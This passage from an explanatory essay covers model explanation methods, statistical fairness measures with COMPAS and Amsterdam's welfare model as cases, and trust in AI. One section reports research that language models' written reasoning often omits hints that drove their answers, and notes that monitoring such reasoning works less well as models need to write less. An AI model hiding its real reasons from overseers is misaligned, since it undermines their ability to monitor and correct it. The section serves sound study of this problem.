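| *x*₁, then *x*₂ | *x*₁: 0.5, *x*₂: 0 | *x*₁: 0.5, *x*₂: 0 |
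| *x*₂, then *x*₁ | *x*₂: 0, *x*₁: 0.5 | *x*₂: 0.5, *x*₁: 0 |
| Average | *x*₁: **0.5**, *x*₂: **0** | *x*₁: **0.25**, *x*₂: **0.25** |

A developer can use the interventional version to find which inputs change the output when altered in the model, while an analyst can use the observational version to find how much each fact about the applicant helps to predict the output. Changing the course entry would not change the score, but an analyst who knows that the applicant took the course can be certain that the score is high.

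Janzing and colleagues argue that only the interventional version is right, because an explanation should not credit an input that the model does not use. Critics object that the interventional version relies on impossible cases. Getting the 0.5 for the course alone requires running the model on applicants who took the course but have no certificate, and no such applicants exist.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020). They trained a model on loan data and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked values with the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, since in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change that such a replacement makes. They also simulated how patients' cells respond to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes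 as the true causes, and the observational ranking found more of them because it spread credit over related genes.

Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version for most explanations of a model, but they also show that it can miss related variables the model doesn't use. When they trained a model to predict death within five years without body mass index, the observational version still gave the index credit because it is related to inputs the model did use. An auditor who suspects that career gaps stand in for disability might want this kind of result, even if the tool has no input for disability.

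Both versions also depend on the average used for comparison. In a linear model, an input's interventional value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the input and its average. If a fifth of applicants have a career gap, the gap contributes −1.2 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.96 to this applicant's *z*, the sum behind the score. If every applicant had a gap, it would contribute zero, even though it would lower everyone's score.

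### When explanation methods disagree

Shapley values are only one family of explanation methods. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for cases close to the one being explained. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often such methods conflict and how people respond.

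In interviews, 22 of 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared more about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output.

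Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method lists, in order, the career gap (lowers the score), experience (raises it) and the certificate (raises it), while another lists the gap (lowers it), the certificate (raises it) and the postcode (lowers it).

| Measure | What it counts | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top inputs in common | 2 of 3 |
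| Rank agreement | The same, in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | In common, with the same direction | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same position and direction | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of order across a chosen set of inputs, from −1 to 1 | Needs full rankings |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both methods put in the same order | Needs full rankings |

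They then compared six methods on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. The results for images depended on whether the methods worked with patches of the picture or single pixels. LIME and a Shapley method, which both used patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that used pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

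In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of conflicting or partly conflicting explanations. When they preferred one, it was often for reasons that had little to do with faithfulness, namely the method's theory or how recent it was (33%), or a better match with their intuition (32%). Of the 14 people who answered about their daily work, 12 (86%) said they either used a personal rule of thumb to resolve disagreements between explanations or had no way of resolving them.

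Many of these conflicts are less serious than they look. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a score of 1 − e^(−5*x*), where *x* is 1. The score has risen by 0.993 since *x* was 0, but it has nearly levelled off, with a slope of only 0.034. A simple gradient method uses that slope and shows that *x* hardly matters, while a method that adds up the slope from 0 attributes the whole 0.993 to *x*. Both are correct, because the first measures the effect of a small change at *x* = 1 and the second measures the whole rise. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share their assumptions. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method of this type can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, so better engineering will not remove every conflict.

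In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the disagreement. They trace it to related inputs, as in the Shapley example, and to inputs that work in combination. Suppose a model contains the term 3*x*₁*x*₂, and *x*₂ is 1 or −1 equally often. One method measures *x*₁ by itself and gives an average effect of zero, while another includes the full combination. If analysts divide the data by the value of *x*₂, both methods give an effect of 3*x*₁ in one half and −3*x*₁ in the other. Dividing the data this way describes the model better and increases agreement.

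Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, instead train the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it, to a degree that can be adjusted. That may suit engineers who use explanations as one check among several. But two methods can agree and both be unfaithful, so agreement alone should not reassure the applicant.

Thackshanaramana used Shapley values throughout and varied the model. In 35.4% of comparisons where two models made the same prediction for the same case, the inputs were ranked very differently, with a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one. For 200 people in a dataset on income, the inputs ranked highest were marital status, relationship and occupation in a tree-based model, and education, sex and age in a linear model.

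The size of this effect is uncertain. The study calculated Shapley values one way for trees and another way for logistic regression. When it used LIME for both on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair fell from 0.26 to 0.08. The models also agreed only on the yes-or-no decision, not on the score. Still, models that work differently should have different faithful explanations, so an employer choosing between two tools that reject the same applicant also chooses which reason the applicant will hear.

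### Language models' written reasoning

A language model can write out what looks like its reasoning before it answers, but this text may leave out what drove the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some tests, they arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks.

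In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

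A model's written reasoning can still be useful when it leaves out a hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that models can omit a simple influence more easily than steps they need to write down to solve a problem. When the researchers made a forbidden task harder, the models had to work through it in writing, where a monitor could see it. This protection weakens as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything down. It also does little for the rejected applicant, because a model can mark down a CV for a career gap without writing out any steps. An auditor can check for this by resubmitting the CV without the gap and comparing the answers.

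Researchers also study models' internal calculations directly. In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it gave a convincing but unfaithful explanation, describing the method taught in schools of carrying the one.

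The researchers traced the paths by building a simpler replacement for parts of the model, then checked the results by intervening in the original. Their account is therefore still a post hoc explanation, though they tested it causally. They said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

This research is often called "mechanistic interpretability", and both words are disputed. *Mechanistic?*, a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, describes four uses of "mechanistic". The strictest requires researchers to show what causes what inside the model, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two refer to a particular community of researchers and to the whole field of interpretability. If "interpretable" means simulatable, tracing one of a network's calculations is not enough to make the network interpretable, because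 no one could work through a large language model by hand.

### Which of these disputes are verbal

The arguments over "transparency" and "mechanistic" are mostly about what the words mean. If Lipton and Mittelstadt each replaced "transparency" with a description of what they meant, they would no longer disagree about the word. A vendor who means disclosure by "explainable" and an applicant who means a justification could resolve their disagreement the same way, provided they agree about what the vendor must provide.

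The two Shapley versions don't contradict each other either, once each has its own name. People still have to choose which one to use, and a developer looking for faults can reasonably choose differently from an auditor looking for a hidden stand-in for disability.

Other disputes are about facts. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what the model did, even if researchers lack a good way to measure faithfulness. The dispute over Rudin's claim about accuracy is also factual.

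Changing the vocabulary will not settle what a rejected applicant should be told, because the employer and the applicant could agree on every number in the model and the meaning of every word and still disagree about that. The employer may want to mention the missing year of experience but not the career gap, while the applicant wants to hear about both and to know why a gap should count at all.

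## Fairness measures and why they cannot all be met

An explanation of one applicant's score cannot show whether the tool treats groups differently. A woman might learn exactly why she scored 0.45 without learning that the tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Finding that out requires comparing the tool's decisions across groups, and a fairness measure is a formula for making that comparison. Researchers have proposed dozens, and in most real situations no tool can satisfy even the best-known ones at once.

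### Right and wrong decisions

A tool that selects some applicants and rejects the rest can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

- **True positive:** it selects a qualified applicant.
- **False positive:** it selects an unqualified applicant.
- **True negative:** it rejects an unqualified applicant.
- **False negative:** it rejects a qualified applicant.

"Positive" refers to whatever the tool is designed to detect, which may be good or bad for the person. In hiring, false negatives hurt qualified applicants. When a positive result means a high risk of crime or fraud, false positives hurt the people wrongly flagged.

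Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two groups, and that 60 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. The tool selects 60 people from the first group and 30 from the second, with these results:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives, TP) | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 12 | 6 |
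| Unqualified but selected (false positives, FP) | 12 | 6 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 28 | 64 |

### The main measures

The best-known measures take one or two rates from a table like this and require them to be equal in both groups.

| Measure | What must be equal | Formula | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate: the share of all applicants who are selected | (TP + FP) / everyone | 60% | 30% |
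| Equal opportunity | True positive rate (TPR): the share of qualified applicants who are selected | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | The TPR and also the false positive rate (FPR): the share of unqualified applicants who are selected | FPR = FP / (FP + TN) | TPR 80%, FPR 30% | TPR 80%, FPR 8.6% |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV): the share of selected applicants who are qualified | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |

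The tool satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. It fails demographic parity, because it selects twice as large a share of the first group as of the second. It also fails equalised odds, because an unqualified applicant in the first group is over three times as likely to get an interview as one in the second.

Calibration applies to scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Scores are calibrated within groups if, among the people in a group who get the score *s*, the share who are qualified is also *s*:

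P(qualified | score = *s*, group) = *s*, for every score and every group.

Calibration requires that, among people who score 0.7, 70% of the women and 70% of the men are qualified. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version, in which the two shares must match each other but need not match the score. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. If everyone selected from the first group scored 0.9 and everyone selected from the second scored 0.6, the scores could be perfectly calibrated, but the share of selected people who are qualified (the PPV) would be 90% in the first group and 60% in the second.

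The philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) lists eleven measures of this kind, some of which have more than one name. Demographic parity is also called "statistical parity", and Chouldechova's "error rate balance" is the same as equalised odds. Arguments about these names are purely verbal, because anyone can check the formulas, but arguments about which formula matters are substantive.

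Two other ideas concern individuals rather than group totals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012. It requires a tool to treat similar people similarly, so that the difference between two people's scores is never larger than a chosen measure of how different the people are:

|*s*(a) − *s*(b)| ≤ *d*(a, b)

Almost everything then depends on *d*. The employer would count a career gap as a difference between two applicants and the applicant who was ill would not, so they would still disagree, now about how to define *d*.

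Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same score if they had belonged to another group and everything affected by group membership had changed accordingly. If an applicant's disability caused a career gap, penalizing the gap breaks this rule because the applicant would have had no gap without the disability. Deleting disability from the data, which Cresswell (2025) calls fairness through unawareness in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, would leave the penalty in place. But people must agree on what causes what before they can test counterfactual fairness, and they often disagree.

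### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, of bias against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above, which the vendor labels medium or high, as "higher risk".

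The vendor, Northpointe, replied that the tool was fair because a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Each side's preferred rates can be calculated from ProPublica's counts:

| Error rate | Black defendants | White defendants | Side that relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, among people who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% | ProPublica |
| Low-risk label, among people who did reoffend (FNR) | 28% | 48% | ProPublica |
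| Did not reoffend, among people with a higher-risk label (1 − PPV) | 37% | 41% | Northpointe |
| Did reoffend, among people with a low-risk label | 35% | 29% | Northpointe |

Both sides could be right about the numbers because they divided by different totals. The data contain 805 Black defendants who had a higher-risk label and did not reoffend. They make up 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the 2,174 who had a higher-risk label.

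Northpointe also objected that ProPublica should not have combined the medium and high risk categories. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that its reporters had followed the company's own user guide, and that the gap grew when they counted only high scores. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labeled high-risk. The reporters answered the charge that they had ignored base rates by saying that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for reoffending, criminal history, age and gender.

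According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset was 45.1% when it should have been 36.2%. This error distorts the predictive values, which depend on the mix of people who did and did not reoffend. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated from only one of those groups. ProPublica's main comparison used these rates, so the correction changes it little.

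New arrests and charges are an imperfect measure of reoffending, so the tool may not be predicting the right thing. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, this measure will miss more offences elsewhere. The four rates in the table cannot reveal this because they are all calculated as if police and court records were accurate.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the gap in COMPAS's error rates was not an accident. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*.

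1. There are *pN* qualified people, and the tool selects a share of them equal to the TPR. So TP = *pN* × TPR.
2. By definition, PPV = TP / (TP + FP). Rearranging gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. There are (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified people. Dividing FP by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor differs whenever the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ as well, unless the tool selects no unqualified people at all or no qualified ones. For the CV tool:

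- First group: 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 30%
- Second group: 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6%

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, no adjustment could have given both groups equal PPVs and equal error rates unless the tool made no mistakes.

The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants one penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the penalties were twelve months and two months in custody, ProPublica's figures would give 10 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about two extra months on average for Black defendants who did not reoffend.

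An employer who wants equal false positive rates in the CV case has to give something up. Two of the possible changes are:

| Version of the tool | TPR (first / second group) | PPV | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 30% / 8.6% |
| Select 15 more unqualified people from the second group | 80% / 80% | 80% / 53% | 30% / 30% |
| Select about 17 people from the first group instead of 60 | 23% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 8.6% / 8.6% |

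Under the first change, the employer wastes 15 interviews. The change could also hurt qualified people in the second group, because recruiters who notice that only 53% of its selected members are qualified have a reason to take those candidates less seriously. The second change harms the first group, where about 46 of the 60 qualified applicants now miss out. The formula shows that someone must be worse off, but it can't be used to decide who that should be.

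Demographic parity conflicts with accuracy even more directly. A perfectly accurate tool would select the 60 qualified people in the first group and the 30 in the second, which violates parity. To select 45 from each group, an employer would have to reject 15 qualified people from the first and invite 15 unqualified people from the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They started from three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. They call the last two "balance" for the positive and negative class. The reasoning takes only a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of qualified people and *y* the average score of unqualified people. If the scores are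 calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so:

*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which means that *y* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)

This gives *y* = 1.5 × (1 − *x*) for the first group and *y* = 0.43 × (1 − *x*) for the second. Balance requires the same *x* and *y* in both equations, which is possible only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person must score 0.

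All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Equal base rates make the two equations identical, and even a useless tool that gives everyone the same score then meets all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come very close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. These results hold for any method of assigning scores, including a recruiter's judgement.

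Some fairness measures can be met together, although people sometimes describe these results as if any two conflicted. The original CV tool satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that calibration is also compatible with equal error rates. For example, suppose the version of the CV tool that selects 45 people from the second group gives scores of 0.8 to the people it selects and 0.3 to those it rejects in the first group, and 0.53 and 0.11 in the second. These scores are calibrated, and a single cut-off of 0.5 produces a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30% in both groups. However, the PPVs and the average scores of qualified people still differ between the groups.

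### When approximate equality is enough

The proofs about exact equality matter less if small differences are acceptable. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested how much accuracy a programme loses by becoming fairer. They studied four settings with limited resources: mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in California, support for pupils likely to drop out of school in El Salvador, and help for US teachers' crowdfunding requests.

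Each programme could help only a fixed number of cases, so a fair tool would find the same share of the people in need in every group. The original models found a larger share in some groups than in others. In the Kansas project, the best models found white people in need 40% to 100% more often than Black people in need. The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off to equalise these shares, known as true positive rates, while keeping the total number of places the same. In all four settings, the share of places that went to people who needed them changed by less than one percentage point.

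This is good evidence that TPRs can be made equal with little loss of accuracy. It has little bearing on the impossibility results, because the study examined the trade-off between one fairness measure and accuracy and did not try to satisfy several measures together. Separate cut-offs are also controversial. Hedden notes that using them might be unfair, and in hiring they may be unlawful.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) calculated which combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value (PPV) are possible if each may differ between groups by a few percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations were possible when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases 20. More were possible when base rates were near 50% and when the PPV was high.

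They then looked for such solutions in five real datasets, covering school tests, loans, diabetes and US census questions. Only three of the 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race had no solution, however many people were selected. One of the three was a German test in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. The gap between racial groups was slightly larger for long commutes in New York, but the base rates were nearer 50% and solutions existed.

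However, the program chose people from datasets that already included their real outcomes, which no employer has when choosing. It therefore showed that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it in advance. Bell and colleagues say that how to find such models is still an open question.

The CV case is also harder than most of theirs because the base rates are 30 points apart. Suppose the TPR and PPV may each differ by five points between the groups, from 77.5% to 82.5%. If the employer uses all of this tolerance to bring the false positive rates closer together, Chouldechova's formula still gives 25% for the first group and 10% for the second. A more accurate tool would help more. With a TPR of 80% in both groups and PPVs of 95% and 90%, the false positive rates would be 6% and 4%, and all three measures would be within five points across the groups. Before arguing over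 who should bear the harm from an inaccurate tool, people can therefore ask whether the vendor could make it more accurate.

Somebody still has to decide that five points is close enough. Comparing more groups also makes the task harder. Bell and colleagues show that dividing groups further, for example into Black women and white men, can widen the largest gap between base rates but cannot narrow it.

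### Whether only calibration matters

Another reply, from Hedden, is that none of the eleven measures is necessary for a prediction to be fair, except perhaps calibration, so failing the others need not matter. In Hedden's deliberately simple example, each person has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. People are assigned at random to one of two rooms. The best possible method is to use the number on the label as the score and predict heads whenever it is above 50%. Nobody's room affects their prediction, so the method seems perfectly fair.

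Suppose the rooms fill up as follows:

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

These are expected values, not the results of one set of throws. The scores are calibrated, but every other comparison in the table fails even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness without being unfair in themselves. On this view, ProPublica's figures would be a good reason to investigate COMPAS, but they could not prove the accusation.

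The example shows that an unequal rate is not always unfair, but it is less clear whether it applies to hiring or criminal justice. Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied in a paper that one of them summarises in Hertweck (2023), *People are not coins*. They argue that each coin's label describes that coin, whereas tools usually predict what one person will do from data about similar people. The CV tool marks down an applicant with a career gap because of how recruiters treated earlier applicants with gaps. Such predictions may need to meet extra conditions to be fair, such as spreading mistakes evenly between groups.

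Calibration is also easy to satisfy. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that, in many settings, ordinary training produces roughly calibrated scores for each group without any effort to make them fair. A tool could give everyone in the first group 0.6 and everyone in the second 0.3. Its scores would be calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.5 would select everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Hedden does not say that calibration is enough for fairness, and accepts that basing scores on group membership might be unfair. But if calibration is the only statistical requirement, statistical tests will rarely detect an unfair tool.

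It is doubtful that fairness requires calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen observes in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased. People also belong to many groups at once. Suppose 60% of women who score 0.6 are qualified, including 80% of those without a career gap and 40% of those with one. The score is calibrated for women overall but not for either subgroup. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group a person belongs to, so supporters of calibration must still decide which groups count.

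Hedden's argument concerns predictions, not what people do with them. A compromise may therefore be possible, in which the vendor is responsible for giving the employer calibrated scores and the employer is responsible for using them fairly when judging applicants. The employer could then accept that the scores are fair and still choose to use them in a way that identifies the same share of each group's qualified applicants.

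### What the data reflect

All these calculations assume that 60 people in one group and 30 in the other really are qualified. In 2016 Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian argued that the choice of a fairness measure rests on assumptions about how the data relate to the qualities that matter. They described two opposing positions. One is that the data show those qualities more or less accurately. The other is that the groups are equal in those qualities, or that decision-makers should treat them as equal, so any large difference between the groups in the data comes from distortion.

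In the CV case, the first position supports measures that rely on the labels, such as equal opportunity and predictive parity, while the second supports demographic parity. Suppose 60 people in the second group are qualified, but recruiters recognised only 30 of them. The tool selects 30 people from that group, so it finds at most half of those who are qualified, even though its TPR measured against the recruiters' labels is 80%. An auditor who used only those labels would report that the tool satisfies equal opportunity and would not detect this shortfall.

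Evidence can settle part of this dispute. An employer could give a random sample of applicants from both groups the same trial task, without looking at the recruiters' ratings, and see whether the gap remains. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, mentions two possible sources of a gap: past discrimination, and too few examples from one group in the training data. More examples could correct the second. But if past discrimination kept people out of the courses that teach the job, the trial task would show a real difference in skill. The two sides could agree on that result and still disagree about whether this employer should make up for the discrimination.

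### Amsterdam's welfare experiment

Amsterdam had to make these choices for Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications that contained errors.

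Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model and results the city supplied. The accompanying story, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), recounts what happened.

The developers took unusual care. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and gave it 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age. But they trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any bias that had influenced those. The first version gave different results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the direction of the bias depended on the measure:

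| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged for investigation | (TP + FP) / everyone | 35% | 53% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 26% | 44% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 14% | 18% |
| False discovery rate (1 − PPV) | FP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing wrong.

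The city decided to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure put too much weight on efficiency. The false positive share is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, whereas the false positive rate divides by only those whose applications were in order. If few people in a group have applications in order, the share can be low even when the model flags most of them. Equalising the share therefore protects groups as a whole better than it protects blameless individuals within them.

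In a test without consequences for applicants, the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also checked its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

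To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among the rest. The gap in the false positive share almost disappeared. The city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, a public description of Smart Check, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

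Other gaps widened, including the difference in the false discovery rate. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than everyone else, and that gap grew too. Lighthouse Reports calls the trade-off involving the false discovery rate mathematically guaranteed, which goes too far. When base rates differ, no imperfect model can remove every gap, but a more accurate one can reduce several at once.

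The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a cut-off set too low explains the extra investigations, but has no simple explanation for the reversal. The impossibility results cannot explain it either, because the model failed on the one measure the city had chosen. A model that meets a fairness measure on past data may not meet it on new applicants.

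In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. The project's manager had wanted another year to improve the algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too.

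The people Smart Check would have scored had opposed it for a different reason. Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. The developers dropped age and several other inputs in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment. It said the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Equal error rates would not have met this objection, because the council did not think the city should be scoring every applicant.

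## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Trust is an attitude that people have towards something they depend on. Trustworthiness is a property of that thing, and it makes trust in it well placed. Reliance is acting on the assumption that the thing will work. Amsterdam could have published every error rate of Smart Check without winning the trust of the people the tool would have scored, because error rates are facts about the tool and not attitudes towards it.

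### Definitions of trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Management researchers use this definition more than any other. It implies that someone with nothing to lose has no need to trust. Trusting someone is also different from being able to predict what they will do. An employee who knows that a manager always punishes whoever brings bad news can predict the manager's reaction, but is less willing to bring bad news as a result.

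Mayer and colleagues apply their definition only to parties that seem to act of their own will. A recruiter who sees the CV tool as an ordinary program could not trust it in this sense, but could trust its vendor.

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) connects trust with goodwill. She imagines a local shop where somebody has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may still rely on the shop, perhaps because they expect fear of the security guards to deter poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, also relied on him without this kind of trust. If he had slept late, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trust, by contrast, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*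 points out that most later writers leave out being let down and make betrayal the mark of trust.

Engineers needed a definition that covers machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See want trust to match what the machine can do. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, the crew trusted it too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

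### Each one without the others

Suppose an employer's recruiters deal with several CV tools:

| Situation | Trust | Trustworthiness | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration impresses a recruiter, who would happily let the tool reject people. The tool makes frequent mistakes, but the employer has not bought it. | Yes | No | No |
| A tool works well and its vendor corrects mistakes promptly. The recruiter is suspicious of it and reads every CV without looking at the scores. | No | Yes | No |
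| A recruiter knows that a tool makes frequent mistakes but has 1,000 applications to deal with in a day, and so interviews the people with the highest scores. | No | No | Yes |

An employer therefore cannot tell from usage figures whether recruiters trust a tool. Lee and See note that lack of time can also reduce use, because operators may be too busy to switch on a system they trust.

The number of applications is an even weaker measure of whether applicants trust the tool. They are vulnerable to its mistakes, but if every employer in their field uses one, they have little choice. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, so applicants without that willingness do not trust the tool in this sense, however often they apply through it.

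### The argument that people cannot trust AI

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that "trustworthy AI" is a mistake in itself. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, responds to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wants people to be able to trust AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Trust is more than reliance. According to affective accounts, the trusted party must be capable of feelings such as goodwill. According to normative accounts, it must be something that people can hold responsible.
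2. AI systems have no emotional states, so they do not fit the affective accounts.
3. People cannot hold AI systems responsible for what they do, so AI systems do not fit the normative accounts either.
4. AI does fit a "rational" account, on which trusting something means judging that it will probably perform as hoped. But that is only a form of reliance.
5. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot trust it, and nobody should call it trustworthy.

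*In AI We Trust* warns that ignoring this conclusion and calling AI trustworthy devalues trust between people, encourages people to see machines as human, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use the machines.

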